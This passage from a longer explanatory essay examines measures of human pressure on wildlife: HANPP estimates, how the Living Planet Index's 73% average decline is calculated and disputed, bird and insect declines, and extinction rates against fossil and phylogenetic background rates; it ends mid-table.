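A fall in HANPP is not always good for animals. The irrigated field yields twice as much as the low-yield one and still has a lower HANPP, because more grows on it than would grow naturally. By this measure it also leaves more for other species, but it may support fewer animals, since high yields usually require pesticides and leave little growing besides a single crop. Matej and colleagues also say that growth above the natural level generally indicates intensive farming that harms wildlife.

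### Estimates of HANPP since 1910

Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated that human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 1910 to 14.8 billion in 2005, or from 13% to 25% of potential plant growth. The economy grew 17-fold over the same period. The human population grew almost fourfold, so HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes a year.

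The main reason is that crop yields rose. In the first half of the century, people appropriated about 2.1 tonnes of plant growth for every tonne they extracted, and by 2005 this had fallen to 1.6. Fossil fuels also helped, because coal, oil and gas replaced much of the firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen, which had to be fed. In Austria before 1950, draft animals took up 15% to 20% of all farmland and plant harvest. Krausmann and colleagues project that HANPP will reach only 27% to 29% by 2050 if these trends continue, but 44% if people also grow very large amounts of plants for energy.

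Published estimates of HANPP range from 19% to about 33%. The highest is an early estimate by Vitousek and colleagues, which *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* still cites. *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, by Haberl, Erb and colleagues, estimates HANPP at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The lowest and most recent estimate, by Matej and colleagues, is 11.7 billion tonnes in 2020, or 19%.

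The lower HANPP estimate for 2020 probably reflects a change in vegetation models more than a real fall since 2005. The figures from Krausmann and colleagues imply a harvest of roughly 9 to 10 billion tonnes in 2005, and Matej and colleagues put it at 10.3 billion in 2020, so harvest, which comes mostly from official statistics, has hardly changed or has risen slightly. Almost all of the difference is in the growth lost through land conversion, which is 4 or 5 billion tonnes in the older study and 1.4 billion in the newer one. Estimates of that loss depend on the vegetation model, and the two studies used different ones. Rising yields could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. The three most recent estimates also come from overlapping teams, so they are closer to successive revisions than to independent measurements.

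Some researchers instead compare HANPP with plant growth in the Holocene before industry, about 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* uses this baseline and gives 10% of it as the most that people can safely take. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites an estimate from the same line of research that HANPP is now 30%. As shares of the 55 billion tonnes, the estimates for 2005 and 2020 would be 27% and 21%. All of these are at least double the proposed limit, though the limit is a judgement about how much ecosystems need.

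HANPP varies greatly between uses of land. These figures for 2020 come from Matej and colleagues.

| Use | HANPP (billion tonnes of carbon) | Share of the land's potential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 5.9 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 3.4 | 15% |
| Forestry | 1.6 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 0.7 | 83% |

The 83% for built-up land follows from the dataset's tonnages, but its published summary gives 20%, which does not match them. Cropland accounts for half of all HANPP but only 12% of the land. Grazing land covers three times as much area as cropland, but most of its plant growth stays in place, so counting both as "farmland" overstates how much food grazing takes from wild animals.

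The trend also differs between regions. HANPP doubled or tripled as a percentage of potential growth in Africa, Asia and Latin America during the 20th century. In western industrial countries it has been stable at about 23% since the 1980s. In the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe it fell from 22% to 16% after communism collapsed, along with much of the farming system. Matej and colleagues map abandoned farmland in the Karlovy Vary region of Czechia, as well as places where human use is still expanding, such as the oil-crop plantations of Central Kalimantan in Indonesia and the forests of Amazonas in Brazil.

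### How much food is left for wild animals

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses data from Krausmann and colleagues to argue that HANPP could serve as a rough index of the food available to wild animals. Estimating the total food supply is probably easier than counting every animal population. The essay compares the method to finding total employment from one large survey instead of adding up separate counts of doctors, lawyers and teachers.

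HANPP was 6.9 billion tonnes in 1910, or 13% of potential plant growth, and 14.8 billion tonnes in 2005, or 25%. These figures imply that potential growth rose from about 53 billion to about 59 billion tonnes, while the amount left for other species fell from about 46 billion to about 44 billion. That is a fall of only about 4%, although HANPP doubled. Because the percentages are rounded, the actual change could be anything from a fall of a tenth to a slight rise. The amount left changed so little because potential growth increased, partly because plants grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide.

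A shrinking total food supply therefore can't be the main reason wild land mammals have lost more than half of their weight since 1850. HANPP doesn't measure hunting, which killed most of the elephants. It also doesn't show what kind of plant growth remains or where. Much of it is wood, which few mammals eat, or grows in places that grassland animals can't use. Dirzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the living weight of the world's land vegetation has fallen by about half since farming began. Yearly growth can still hold steady, because a hectare of grass may add nearly as much carbon in a year as a hectare of forest while weighing far less. Animals that nest in old trees lose their homes even if plant growth stays the same.

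### Human use of the sea

The maps and HANPP figures above cover only land. Similar measures are harder to interpret at sea. Fishing mostly removes animals and leaves the water as it was, although nets dragged along the bottom also damage the seabed. A map of fished areas can use the same colour for a patch that one boat crosses in a year and a patch that fleets work every day. As on land, how much marine wilderness remains depends on how much human activity the definition allows. The total weight of marine animals is a better guide to what people have taken, because the largest animals have become scarce even though most of the ocean looks untouched from above.

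### Land that has lost its animals

Land can also look untouched in satellite images and have few large animals left. None of the influence maps measures whether the animals are still there. In the rainforests of Veracruz, Mexico, Dirzo and colleagues found that clearing and breaking up the forest left too little habitat for large mammals and gave poachers access to areas they could not reach before.

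Range maps show this kind of loss more directly, by comparing where a species used to live with where it lives now. In 2017, Ceballos, Ehrlich and Dirzo did this for 177 mammal species. Just under half had lost at least 80% of their range, according to the later summary by Dirzo and colleagues. The summary gives the period as 1990 to 2015, which is probably a misprint for 1900 to 2015. The 177 species are less than 3% of mammal species, and they are probably not typical, because good historical maps exist mainly for large and well-known animals. African elephants, hippos and black rhinos have disappeared from many parts of their former ranges, as have bison, wolves and grizzly bears in North America.

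Land conversion alone could account for some of these losses. Based on figures from Ellis and colleagues, a species that lived only on grassland and could not survive on intensively used land would have lost about 84% of its range. People use less of the land intensively in forests, deserts and tundra, so an 80% loss for species there points more to hunting or the breaking up of habitat.

*A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* uses expert estimates of how much of each species' natural abundance remains, covering plants and vertebrates together. The results range from 48% in Rwanda to 87% in Namibia and Botswana, with Nigeria at 53%. Because the index weights every species equally and most places have more plant than vertebrate species, a country could lose most of its large mammals and still score well.

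The lowest estimates of intact land, at a few percent, come from definitions that require land to have both little human activity and its original animals. If 500 out of 1,000 squares on a map have low human influence, but hunters have wiped out at least one large mammal species in nine tenths of those 500, only 50 squares, or 5% of the map, count as intact. This requirement is strict, since a forest that has lost one species fails even if it has kept hundreds of others. But it accounts for the loss of animals such as elephants and jaguars, the kind people have displaced most, which a map of roads and fields would not show.

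## How monitored animal populations have changed since 1970

Monitored populations of wild vertebrates shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026). The figure is the latest result of the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) produces with the conservation organisation WWF. The index covers mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and it uses repeated counts of animals instead of models of how many a landscape could hold. The 73% is an average of the changes in each population's size, and is easily mistaken for the share of animals lost.

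### How the index is calculated

In the index, a population is a group of animals of one species that researchers have monitored in one place. They may have counted the animals, measured their density, or recorded a stand-in such as the number of nests. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, set out the calculation, which has five main steps:

1. For each population, take the logarithm of each year's count divided by the previous year's count.
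2. Average these yearly log changes across all populations of the same species.
3. Average the species within each animal group in each region, such as the land birds of tropical Africa.
4. Combine the groups and regions, giving more weight to those with more species.
5. Set the index at 1 in 1970 and multiply it each year by 10 to the power of that year's average log change.

Many populations have gaps in their records. If a population has fewer than six counts, and the counts are not from consecutive years, the researchers assume it changed at a constant rate between counts. For fuller records, they fit a smooth curve through the counts.

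A hypothetical index of two species, with one population each and no weighting, shows what the method does.

| | Start | End | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 100 | 10 | −1 |
| Population B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total animals | 10,100 | 10,010 | |

The average log change is −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is 0.316, so the index falls by 68%. The total number of animals falls by only 0.9%. If population A shrank at a constant rate over ten years, its log change would be −0.1 a year and the average log change would be −0.05. The index would fall to 0.891 of its previous value each year, which also gives 0.316 after ten years.

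This kind of average is a geometric mean, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite. A population that falls from 100 to 50 therefore cancels out one that rises from 100 to 200, whereas an ordinary average of −50% and +100% would show a 25% gain. McRae et al. (2025), in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, also defend the geometric mean as an early warning, because it responds when populations start to shrink, well before a species disappears.

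Very few populations have records going back to 1970, so the index links changes in different populations at different times. Suppose researchers monitored ten populations for five years each, one after another, and each shrank by 12% in that time. The index would fall by 72% over the 50 years, although researchers saw no population fall by more than 12%. That is a reasonable estimate if the populations kept shrinking when nobody was counting them, but it overstates the decline if researchers tended to count during bad years.

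### Weighting by the number of species

Researchers have monitored animals much more in rich, temperate countries than in the tropics. McRae, Marconi and colleagues analysed a version of the public data in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. Two thirds of the land populations in that version were in North America or in the region that includes Europe and northern Asia, and a tenth were in the Neotropics, which cover South and Central America and the Caribbean.

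The index team has corrected for this since 2012 by weighting each group by its share of known species. On land in the Neotropics, reptiles and amphibians get 48% of the weight, birds 39% and mammals 13%. If 80 monitored bird species and 10 mammal species there held steady while 10 reptile and amphibian species each fell by 90%, the geometric mean would fall by 21% without the weights and by 67% with them.

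Weighting is the right correction if the ten monitored species are typical of the region's reptiles and amphibians, but it magnifies the error if they are not.

Within land, fresh water and sea, the weights depend on the number of species, but the three count equally in the global index. In the 2026 edition, the average decline was 85% in fresh water, 69% on land and 59% at sea. The geometric mean of the corresponding index values (0.15, 0.31 and 0.41) gives the headline decline of 73%. Land and sea alone would give a decline of 64%.

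### The results of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species, or 7.4% of known vertebrate species, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WWF* (2026). The index includes 16% of known bird species and 14% of mammals, but only 6% of fish and 3% of reptiles and amphibians, according to Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022, since updated).

The table compares the 2026 results with those of the 2024 edition, whose data ended in 2020. The regional figures cover land and freshwater species. The 2026 figures for the world, freshwater, land, the sea, Latin America and Africa come from ZSL's *Living Planet Index* and Daily Sabah (2026). The figure for Asia and the Pacific comes from allAfrica's *Africa's Wildlife Population Plunges By 80% in Five Decades, WWF Warns* (2026), and the one for Europe and Central Asia from ČT24's *Za padesát let zmizely tři čtvrtiny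 volně žijících obratlovců* (2026).

| | Average decline, 2024 edition | 95% interval, 2024 edition | Average decline, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73% | 67% to 78% | 73% |
| Fresh water | 85% | 77% to 90% | 85% |
| Land | 69% | 55% to 79% | 69% |
| Sea | 56% | 43% to 66% | 59% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 95% | 90% to 97% | 95% |
| Africa | 76% | 49% to 89% | 80% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 60% | 36% to 76% | 49% |
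| Europe and Central Asia | 35% | 10% to 53% | About 23% |

North America's average decline in the 2024 edition was 39%, with an interval of 14% to 57%.

The 2026 edition added data for earlier years as well as for 2021 and 2022, which shifted whole lines on the graph, so the differences between the two columns of results are not trends. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, notes that the number of African species in the data rose by 38% between the editions, after a deliberate effort to find more data there. The smaller declines in Asia and Europe are therefore not evidence that wildlife there recovered in two years, and every 2026 figure in the table lies within the 2024 interval. The headline decline changed from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024 for similar reasons. For example, the team stopped counting introduced species.

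The 1970 baseline also affects the comparison between regions. Yann Laurans of WWF France told the French broadcaster RFI that Africa still had very rich wildlife in the 1970s, while much of Europe had already lost a great deal. Europe's smaller decline therefore does not mean that it has more wildlife left.

An average decline of 73% over 52 years is equivalent to about 2.5% a year:

0.975⁵² = 0.27

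A population that shrank by 2.5% a year would fall from 1,000 animals to 975 in the first year, halve in about 27 years and have about 270 left after 52. A loss this small is hard to notice from one year to the next, and many populations fluctuate by far more.

### How the average can fall when half of populations do not

According to Ritchie, 50% of the monitored populations declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable. The 2024 edition counted a population as stable if it changed by less than 5% over its monitoring period.

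The average can still fall steeply if the declines are larger than the increases. If 43 of 100 populations doubled, seven held steady and 50 shrank by 96%, their geometric mean would fall by 73%. The real declines don't have to be that extreme to produce such a fall, because the weighting adds to their effect. Deinet and colleagues found some of the largest shares of strongly declining populations among Neotropical reptiles and amphibians and African freshwater fish, both of which have large weights. Linking short records also adds to the effect, because a population that fell moderately in a few years can contribute a steep yearly rate.

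Some of the growing populations belong to species that people have protected, such as tigers and green turtles. Rebecca Shaw, WWF's chief scientist, says in Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) that these recoveries have been too few to change the direction of the global index.

### What the 73% does not mean

The index does not measure how many animals have died, how many species have disappeared, or what share of populations is shrinking, but news coverage often confuses it with these figures. For example, ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news service, headlined its report on the 2026 edition with the claim that three quarters of wild vertebrates had vanished in fifty years.

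The true loss of animals could be smaller or larger than the index suggests. It was far smaller in the two-population example because the large population held steady. Our World in Data gives a real case where it was larger. Between 1980 and 2017, poaching cut Tanzania's black rhinos from 3,795 to 160, while Botswana's rose from 30 to 50. The two countries together lost 95% of their black rhinos, but the geometric mean of the two changes is a fall of only about 74%. Botswana's gain of 20 rhinos raises the average substantially because it started with so few.

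The index is evidence that many vertebrate populations have shrunk quickly within one human lifetime. It does not measure the probability that a population shrinks, which is close to half in these data, or the share of all animals that humans have displaced.

### Do a few extreme declines drive the average?

A geometric mean is very sensitive to large falls. If nine of ten populations stay the same and the other shrinks by 99%, an ordinary average gives a decline of about 10%, but the geometric mean gives 37%.

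Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, found that fewer than 3% of populations drove the average decline in the Living Planet Index, which was then put at more than 50%. When they removed those populations, the global trend became an increase. They argued that a cluster of collapses among otherwise steady populations is a different problem from a general decline and calls for a different response. Robin Freeman, a member of the index team, co-wrote the paper.

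The team now recalculates the index without the most extreme populations at both ends. In the 2024 edition, removing the top and bottom 10% reduced the average decline from 73% to 61%. In the 2026 edition, the same step reduced the decline to 64%, and removing 2.5% or 5% changed it by only a few percentage points.

This is only a partial answer, because Leung and colleagues removed the steepest declines but kept the steepest increases. Removing only the worst cases raises any average, so their result does not show that the other 97% of populations are healthy. Removing both extremes does not show that the decline is general either, because the extreme increases were offsetting part of the extreme declines. Both tests are compatible with the counts of rising and falling populations, which suggest that declines are common but far from universal, and that the steepest declines are steeper than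 the steepest increases.

### Random fluctuations

Animal numbers go up and down by chance, and so do counts of them. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index* gives the example of a birdwatcher who misses a bird because it happens to fly off. Such chance changes may not cancel out in a geometric mean, even over thousands of populations.

Suppose two populations each have 100 animals. By chance, one gains 50 and the other loses 50. The total is still 200, but an index based on the geometric mean falls by 13%, because halving a population is a larger proportional change than increasing it by half. If both populations return to 100, so does the index. If they instead keep fluctuating from their new sizes, the index stays too low.

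Buschke, Hagan and colleagues measured this effect in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index* (2021) by comparing the published index with versions in which they had randomised the changes. They concluded that random fluctuations exaggerated the global decline by 9.6%. This flaw is real but modest compared with the 68% decline reported in the 2020 edition, and they said that their results confirmed a substantial fall. McRae and colleagues accept that the index is biased downwards when populations drift in this way.

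### Zeros and sparse records

Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) argued more broadly in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* that the method makes the decline look larger than it is. They recalculated the index with different rules for zeros and for populations with few counts, and found smaller declines. Some of their unweighted versions showed increases.

Zero has no logarithm, so the index team adds 1% of a population's average count to every value in any record that contains a zero. If the counts are 50, 50, 50 and 0, the team adds 0.375 to each, which turns the last year's change into a 134-fold fall. The team then caps any change between two years at tenfold. Even with the cap, if one of ten populations had such a zero and the other nine stayed steady, an unweighted index would fall by 21%.

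Recording a fall to zero is a fair way to show a local extinction if the animals really died out, but the fall is false if observers merely missed them. A mistaken zero does less harm in the middle of a record than at the end, because the next count usually brings an equally large rise that corrects it.

Toszogyova and colleagues treated every zero as a missing count. In their reply, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, McRae and colleagues say this would hide real local extinctions. They also identify several ways in which the critics departed from the published method:

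- The critics turned off the tenfold cap, which increased the effect of their other changes on the global index by 9%.
- They split records in two wherever they removed a zero from the middle, which left more records with too few counts to keep.
- They apparently kept overlapping surveys of the same animals, though this made little difference.
- They used a population of adders as an example of undue influence, although the index team had excluded it since 2020.

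These objections explain only part of the gap between the two sets of results. McRae and colleagues confirmed that removing zeros makes the decline smaller even when the rest of the published method is unchanged. Treating zeros as missing barely changed a separate index for Canada but had a larger effect on the global one. The team suggests that it could eventually treat zeros differently depending on where they fall in a record.

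The dispute over sparse records matters more. According to Our World in Data, the team's own tests for the 2026 edition show that leaving out records of fewer than 3, 5 or 10 years reduces the average decline by 24 to 34 percentage points. With the 10-year minimum, the decline is about 40% instead of 73%, or about 1% a year instead of 2.5%.

The number of counts in these records probably matters more than the number of years they span, though Our World in Data describes them as short. Deinet and colleagues tested the two separately for the 2024 edition. Leaving out records that spanned less than 5 or 10 years changed the final result by only 7 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Requiring at least 3, 5 or 10 counts had a stronger effect and removed 21%, 39% and 59% of the data, respectively.

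The index team keeps the sparse records because most of them come from poorly monitored places and animals. The table shows the results for land populations when McRae and colleagues applied the critics' rules, including a minimum of five counts.

| Region | Populations before | Populations after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and northern Asia | 2,267 | 1,853 | 18% |
| North America | 3,050 | 2,396 | 21% |
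| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,011 | 435 | 57% |
| Tropical Asia and the Pacific | 828 | 333 | 60% |
| South and Central America | 811 | 172 | 79% |

The smaller decline may therefore partly reflect the removal of tropical animals from the data, and not just of unreliable records. For example, discarding all records with only two counts would remove a study of 42 bird species in Africa, which found declines in savanna birds of prey over 20 to 40 years. Two counts that far apart can be good evidence of a large decline.

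Deinet and colleagues also defend the use of sparse records with weaker evidence. They cite a 2019 study that took samples from long bird records and found that statistically significant trends in the samples were usually in the right direction. But the index also depends on the size of each change, and the study covered only birds.

McRae and colleagues also tested whether poor data from the 1970s had distorted the index. When they started it in 1980, 1990 and 2000 instead, they found average declines of 2.5% to 2.8% a year, almost the same as from 1970. This is good evidence against the claim that the early years are responsible for the fall, but it doesn't show whether zeros or sparse records bias the later years too.

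The team has kept its original rules for now while it looks for more data and tests alternatives. It argues that nobody can show that the index overestimates the decline, because nobody knows the true average. For the same reason, nobody can show that the 73% is accurate. The 95% interval of 67% to 78% in the 2024 edition leaves out the uncertainty over these rules, so the true range is much wider. The direction of the global trend is more certain, because the index still fell in every test the team reports for the 2026 edition.

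Outside researchers can't check 5,005 of the records in the 2024 index, about one in seven, because the owners supplied them on condition that they stay confidential.

### Which animals get counted

Even a perfect formula would not make the monitored populations typical of all vertebrates. Hannah Wauchope, Gary Powney and Nick Isaac, ecologists who work on biodiversity data, explain in allAfrica (2026) that the monitored populations could be faring better or worse than vertebrates overall.

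Researchers often count animals in protected areas, and a preliminary analysis by the three ecologists suggests that the index also has too many records from largely undisturbed habitat. Animals there should be doing better than elsewhere, so the index could understate the decline. Suppose half of a region's populations live in parks and hold steady, while the other half live outside and shrink by 80%. The average decline, using a geometric mean, is 55%. If nine in ten monitored populations live in the parks, the index shows a decline of only 15%.

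Researchers also tend to study species that are already in trouble, and governments keep records of species that people harvest, such as fish. Both kinds are more likely to decline than others, so they could make the index too low. Weighting by region and animal group cannot correct for either problem, because both occur within regions and groups. Wauchope and her co-authors say that nobody yet fully understands how the biases combine.

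### North American birds

Birds in the United States and Canada have some of the best long-term records of any wild animals, so researchers can estimate how many have disappeared as well as the average change. *Decline of the North American avifauna* (Rosenberg et al., 2019) combined population estimates for 529 species with trends from long-running surveys and found that the two countries had about 2.9 billion fewer breeding birds than in 1970, a loss of 29%.

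Most of the missing birds belonged to common families such as sparrows, warblers and blackbirds. Grassland birds declined by 53%, but ducks and geese increased, helped by hunting rules and wetland protection. About 57% of species declined, so the split between falling and rising species was roughly as even as that between populations in the Living Planet Index.

The 29% is a share of all individual birds, so common species affect it far more than rare ones. The index's 39% for North America averages proportional changes and also includes mammals, reptiles, amphibians and freshwater fish, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both sources use counts from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers record birds along set routes.

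Weather radar provides a check that doesn't depend on volunteers' ability to find and identify birds. Rosenberg and colleagues used it to estimate the total weight of birds migrating overhead at night each spring, which fell by about 14% between 2007 and 2017. The radar record is short and leaves out birds that don't migrate at night.

Later work suggests that the losses have continued. *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant* (Johnston et al., 2025) maps changes in 495 species between 2007 and 2021, using birdwatchers' checklists. About three quarters of the species declined. For 83% of species, the steepest declines were where they were most common, which is worrying because those places hold so many of the birds.

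### Insects

The global Living Planet Index leaves out insects, although ZSL has begun to add butterflies to its database. Most insect species have no long-term counts, and insect numbers can change manyfold from one year to the next, so trends are harder to detect than in birds.

Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances*, combined 166 long-term surveys from 1,676 sites. The number of land insects fell by about 9% a decade, while freshwater insects increased by about 11%. Over 50 years, those rates would compound to a 38% loss on land and a 69% gain in fresh water.

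The increase in freshwater insects and the 85% average decline in freshwater vertebrates can both be correct. Cleaner rivers may have helped insects in Europe and North America, where most of the surveys took place, while dams and fishing reduced fish elsewhere. A few abundant insect species can also raise the total while others disappear.

Desquilbet and colleagues (2020) objected in a published comment that some surveys came from sites where local disturbances or experiments had changed insect numbers, and that a rise in freshwater insects does not necessarily mean the water is healthy. Polluted water can support large numbers of a few tolerant species. Like the data in the Living Planet Index, the surveys came mostly from rich countries, so they provide little information about the tropics, where most insect species live.

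The evidence for declines on land has since become stronger. *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* (van Klink et al., 2023) found that the species that had once been most common declined the most. *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century* (Edwards et al., 2025) combined surveys from across the country and estimated that total butterfly numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12% a decade, slightly faster than the earlier estimate for land insects.

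## How fast species are being lost

By mid-2024, IUCN had assessed about 163,000 species for its Red List and classed 989 of them, or 0.6%, as extinct or extinct in the wild. These totals come from *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025). The list counts only extinctions since 1500.

Researchers judge whether 0.6% is a lot by comparing it with the background rate, at which species would die out without human influence. Estimates of the current rate range from less than ten times to more than a thousand times the background rate. Ecologists also disagree about whether the losses amount to a mass extinction and whether they are still speeding up.

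### Extinct and threatened species

The counts of extinct species in the table come from *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2015), which used the 2014 Red List. "Probably extinct" adds species that are extinct in the wild and those IUCN tags as possibly extinct. The last column gives IUCN's more recent figures for threatened species.

| Group | Species assessed | Confirmed extinct since 1500 | Confirmed or probably extinct | Threatened now |
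|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5,513 | 77 (1.4%) | 111 (2.0%) | About 26% |
| Birds | 10,425 | 140 (1.3%) | 163 (1.6%) | About 12% |
| Amphibians | 6,414 | 34 (0.5%) | 148 (2.3%) | About 41% |

The shares of mammal and bird species that are extinct have barely changed since. In the 2020 Red List, 249 (1.5%) of the 16,124 mammal and bird species with enough data to judge were extinct (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022, *The Sixth Mass Extinction*).

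Amphibians have the lowest share of confirmed extinctions but the highest share of threatened species. Their losses are recent. Ceballos and colleagues estimate that more than 100 amphibian species have disappeared since 1980, and assessors have not yet confirmed most of these losses. A fungal disease has been a major cause.

The Red List also leaves out species that died out before 1500. People may have wiped out as many as 1,800 bird species on tropical Pacific islands in the past 2,000 years, about 13 times the number of confirmed bird extinctions in the table, but most of these island species were lost before 1500.

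### Extinctions per million species-years

A group with more species will usually have more extinctions, and so will a longer period. Researchers therefore measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY):

rate = extinctions ÷ (number of species × years) × 1,000,000

Following 10,000 species for 100 years gives a million species-years. A rate of 2 E/MSY therefore means two extinctions per century among 10,000 species.

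In the data from Ceballos and colleagues, 35 of the 5,513 mammal species died out between 1900 and 2014. Over about 628,000 species-years, that is a rate of 56 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Adding the 34 probable extinctions raises the rate to 110 E/MSY.

Dividing a million by the rate gives a species' expected lifespan in years. An average species lasts 500,000 years at 2 E/MSY and about 18,000 years at 56 E/MSY.

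Rates for small groups are unreliable. One extinction in a century among 100 species gives 100 E/MSY, and no extinctions gives zero.

### Estimating the background rate from fossils

The simplest fossil method uses the time between a species' first and last appearance in the rocks. If species typically last a million years, the background rate is about 1 E/MSY, and if they last ten million, it is about 0.1. Most early estimates fell in this range. They relied mainly on marine invertebrates, which leave many fossils but probably last longer as species than vertebrates do.

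Barnosky and colleagues estimated a higher rate for mammals, 1.8 E/MSY, in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011). They charted when thousands of mammal species appeared and disappeared, and calculated average extinction rates over intervals from single years to millions of years.

Many fossil studies count genera instead of species because fossils of individual species are hard to tell apart. Andermann and colleagues point out that this makes extinction look slower. If every genus had five species and lost four, 80% of species would be extinct but no genus would be.

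The length of the interval matters even more. Suppose that half of 10,000 species die out within 1,000 years, and almost no others die out in the rest of a million years. The rate over those 1,000 years is about 500 E/MSY. If the rocks can only be dated to the nearest million years, the same 5,000 extinctions give a rate of about 0.5 E/MSY. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, 2025) warns that most fossil data are too coarse to show such bursts. Comparing a modern rate over one century with a fossil rate over a million years can therefore exaggerate how unusual the present is.

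### Estimating the background rate from family trees

The second method uses the DNA of living species. Biologists build a family tree and estimate when each branch split, using the number of genetic differences and some fossils of known age. The tree contains only lineages with living descendants, but its shape still gives some information about those that died out.

Suppose each lineage has a 20% chance of splitting and a 10% chance of dying out in any million years. Over most of the tree's history, the number of branches grows by roughly 10% per million years, the difference between the two. Near the present, it grows by closer to 20%, because many young lineages that will eventually die out have not done so yet. Subtracting the earlier growth rate from the recent one gives an estimate of the extinction rate, here 0.1 E/MSY.

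Biologists dispute how well this works, because a real increase in the rate at which new species form would produce the same pattern. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, tried to reduce the problem by combining many evolutionary trees of plants and animals. Their median estimates ranged from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY. They found no sign that the number of species was generally falling before humans, which implies that species normally form faster than they die out. They concluded that the background rate is probably about 0.1 E/MSY and that current rates are about 1,000 times higher.

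### Tens, hundreds or a thousand times faster

The table divides the two rates for mammals since 1900 by three background rates.

| Background rate (E/MSY) | Confirmed extinctions only (56 E/MSY) | With probable extinctions (110 E/MSY) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, rounded up from Barnosky and colleagues | 28 times | 55 times |
| 1, upper end of older estimates | 56 times | 110 times |
| 0.1, De Vos and colleagues | 560 times | 1,100 times |

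Claims that species are going extinct "tens", "hundreds" or "a thousand" times faster than normal can all come from the same list of extinct species. Using the lowest estimate of the background rate instead of the highest makes the multiple 20 times larger, while adding probable extinctions only doubles it.

Ceballos and colleagues chose a background rate of 2 E/MSY to make their test conservative. At that rate, nine of the vertebrate species they studied would be expected to have died out since 1900. The confirmed number is 198, or 22 times as many, and adding probable extinctions brings it to 477, or 53 times as many. For individual groups over the same period, losses range from 8 times the expected number for confirmed reptile extinctions to 100 times for amphibians when probable extinctions are included.

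The reptile and fish figures are weaker than the others because assessors had covered fewer than half of the known species. Ceballos and colleagues also assumed that all vertebrates have the same background rate as mammals. Still, the mammal background rate would have to be 28 times higher than their already high estimate to match the confirmed losses since 1900, so those losses are very unlikely to be normal.

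### What would count as a mass extinction

The most common definition of a mass extinction is the loss of at least 75% of species within a geologically short time, often put at two million years. The asteroid impact that ended the age of dinosaurs killed only just enough species to meet that threshold. By this definition, a sixth mass extinction has not happened. Even Cowie and colleagues accept this, although they think one has probably begun.

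*A Sixth Mass Extinction? How Linguistic Uncertainty Shapes Our Understanding of the Biodiversity Crisis* notes that the literature has no agreed definition of a mass extinction. Researchers have counted from two to 61 past mass extinctions, depending on the criteria.

The forecasts depend mostly on whether and how soon threatened species die out. If mammals kept dying out at 56 extinctions per million species-years, it would take about 25,000 years to lose 75% of them. If all threatened mammals, 26% of the total, died out within a century, and the same share of the remaining species died out in each later century, it would take about 460 years. Cowie and colleagues cite an estimate that a mass extinction could happen within one or a few centuries, which would require a much higher extinction rate than the one recorded so far.

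Hatfield and colleagues compared human-caused extinctions over the last 130,000 years, including the loss of large prehistoric mammals, with earlier extinction events. They concluded that the human-caused losses are far smaller than those caused by the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, but have probably surpassed most extinction events since. A possible exception is the Eocene–Oligocene transition about 34 million years ago, when the climate cooled and western Europe lost up to 77% of the species in one group of hoofed mammals found only there. That event unfolded over millions of years, according to the University of York's *Humans driving extinctions on scale not seen since dinosaurs, scientists say* (2025).

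*Forty years later*, a review of the five largest extinctions in the marine fossil record, ranks the current loss as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years, but notes that the total number of species lost so far is still very small. Much of the dispute over whether to call the losses a mass extinction is about whether to judge them by their rate or their total.

### The dispute over lost genera

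When the last species in a genus dies out, the tree of life loses a larger branch than when a species leaves close relatives behind. In *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) found that 73 of about 5,400 genera of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians had disappeared since 1500, or 1.3%.

They expected only about two losses without humans, so the actual number is 35 times higher. The expected figure assumes a mammal background rate of 0.75 genera per million genus-years, and the only stated source for that rate is a personal communication from Anthony Barnosky. Barnosky also led the 2011 study and co-wrote the 2015 paper by Ceballos and colleagues, so the three results are less independent than they look.

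Ceballos and Ehrlich also calculated that if 370 endangered genera died out by 2100, the extinction rate since 1800 would be 354 times the background rate. This figure shows how much is at risk, but it is not a forecast, because it assumes that conservation saves none of these genera.

Wiens and Saban repeated the exercise for all plants and animals on the Red List. They found that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species, or 0.45%, were extinct.

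| Group | Extinct genera | Share of genera |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 37 | 1.6% |
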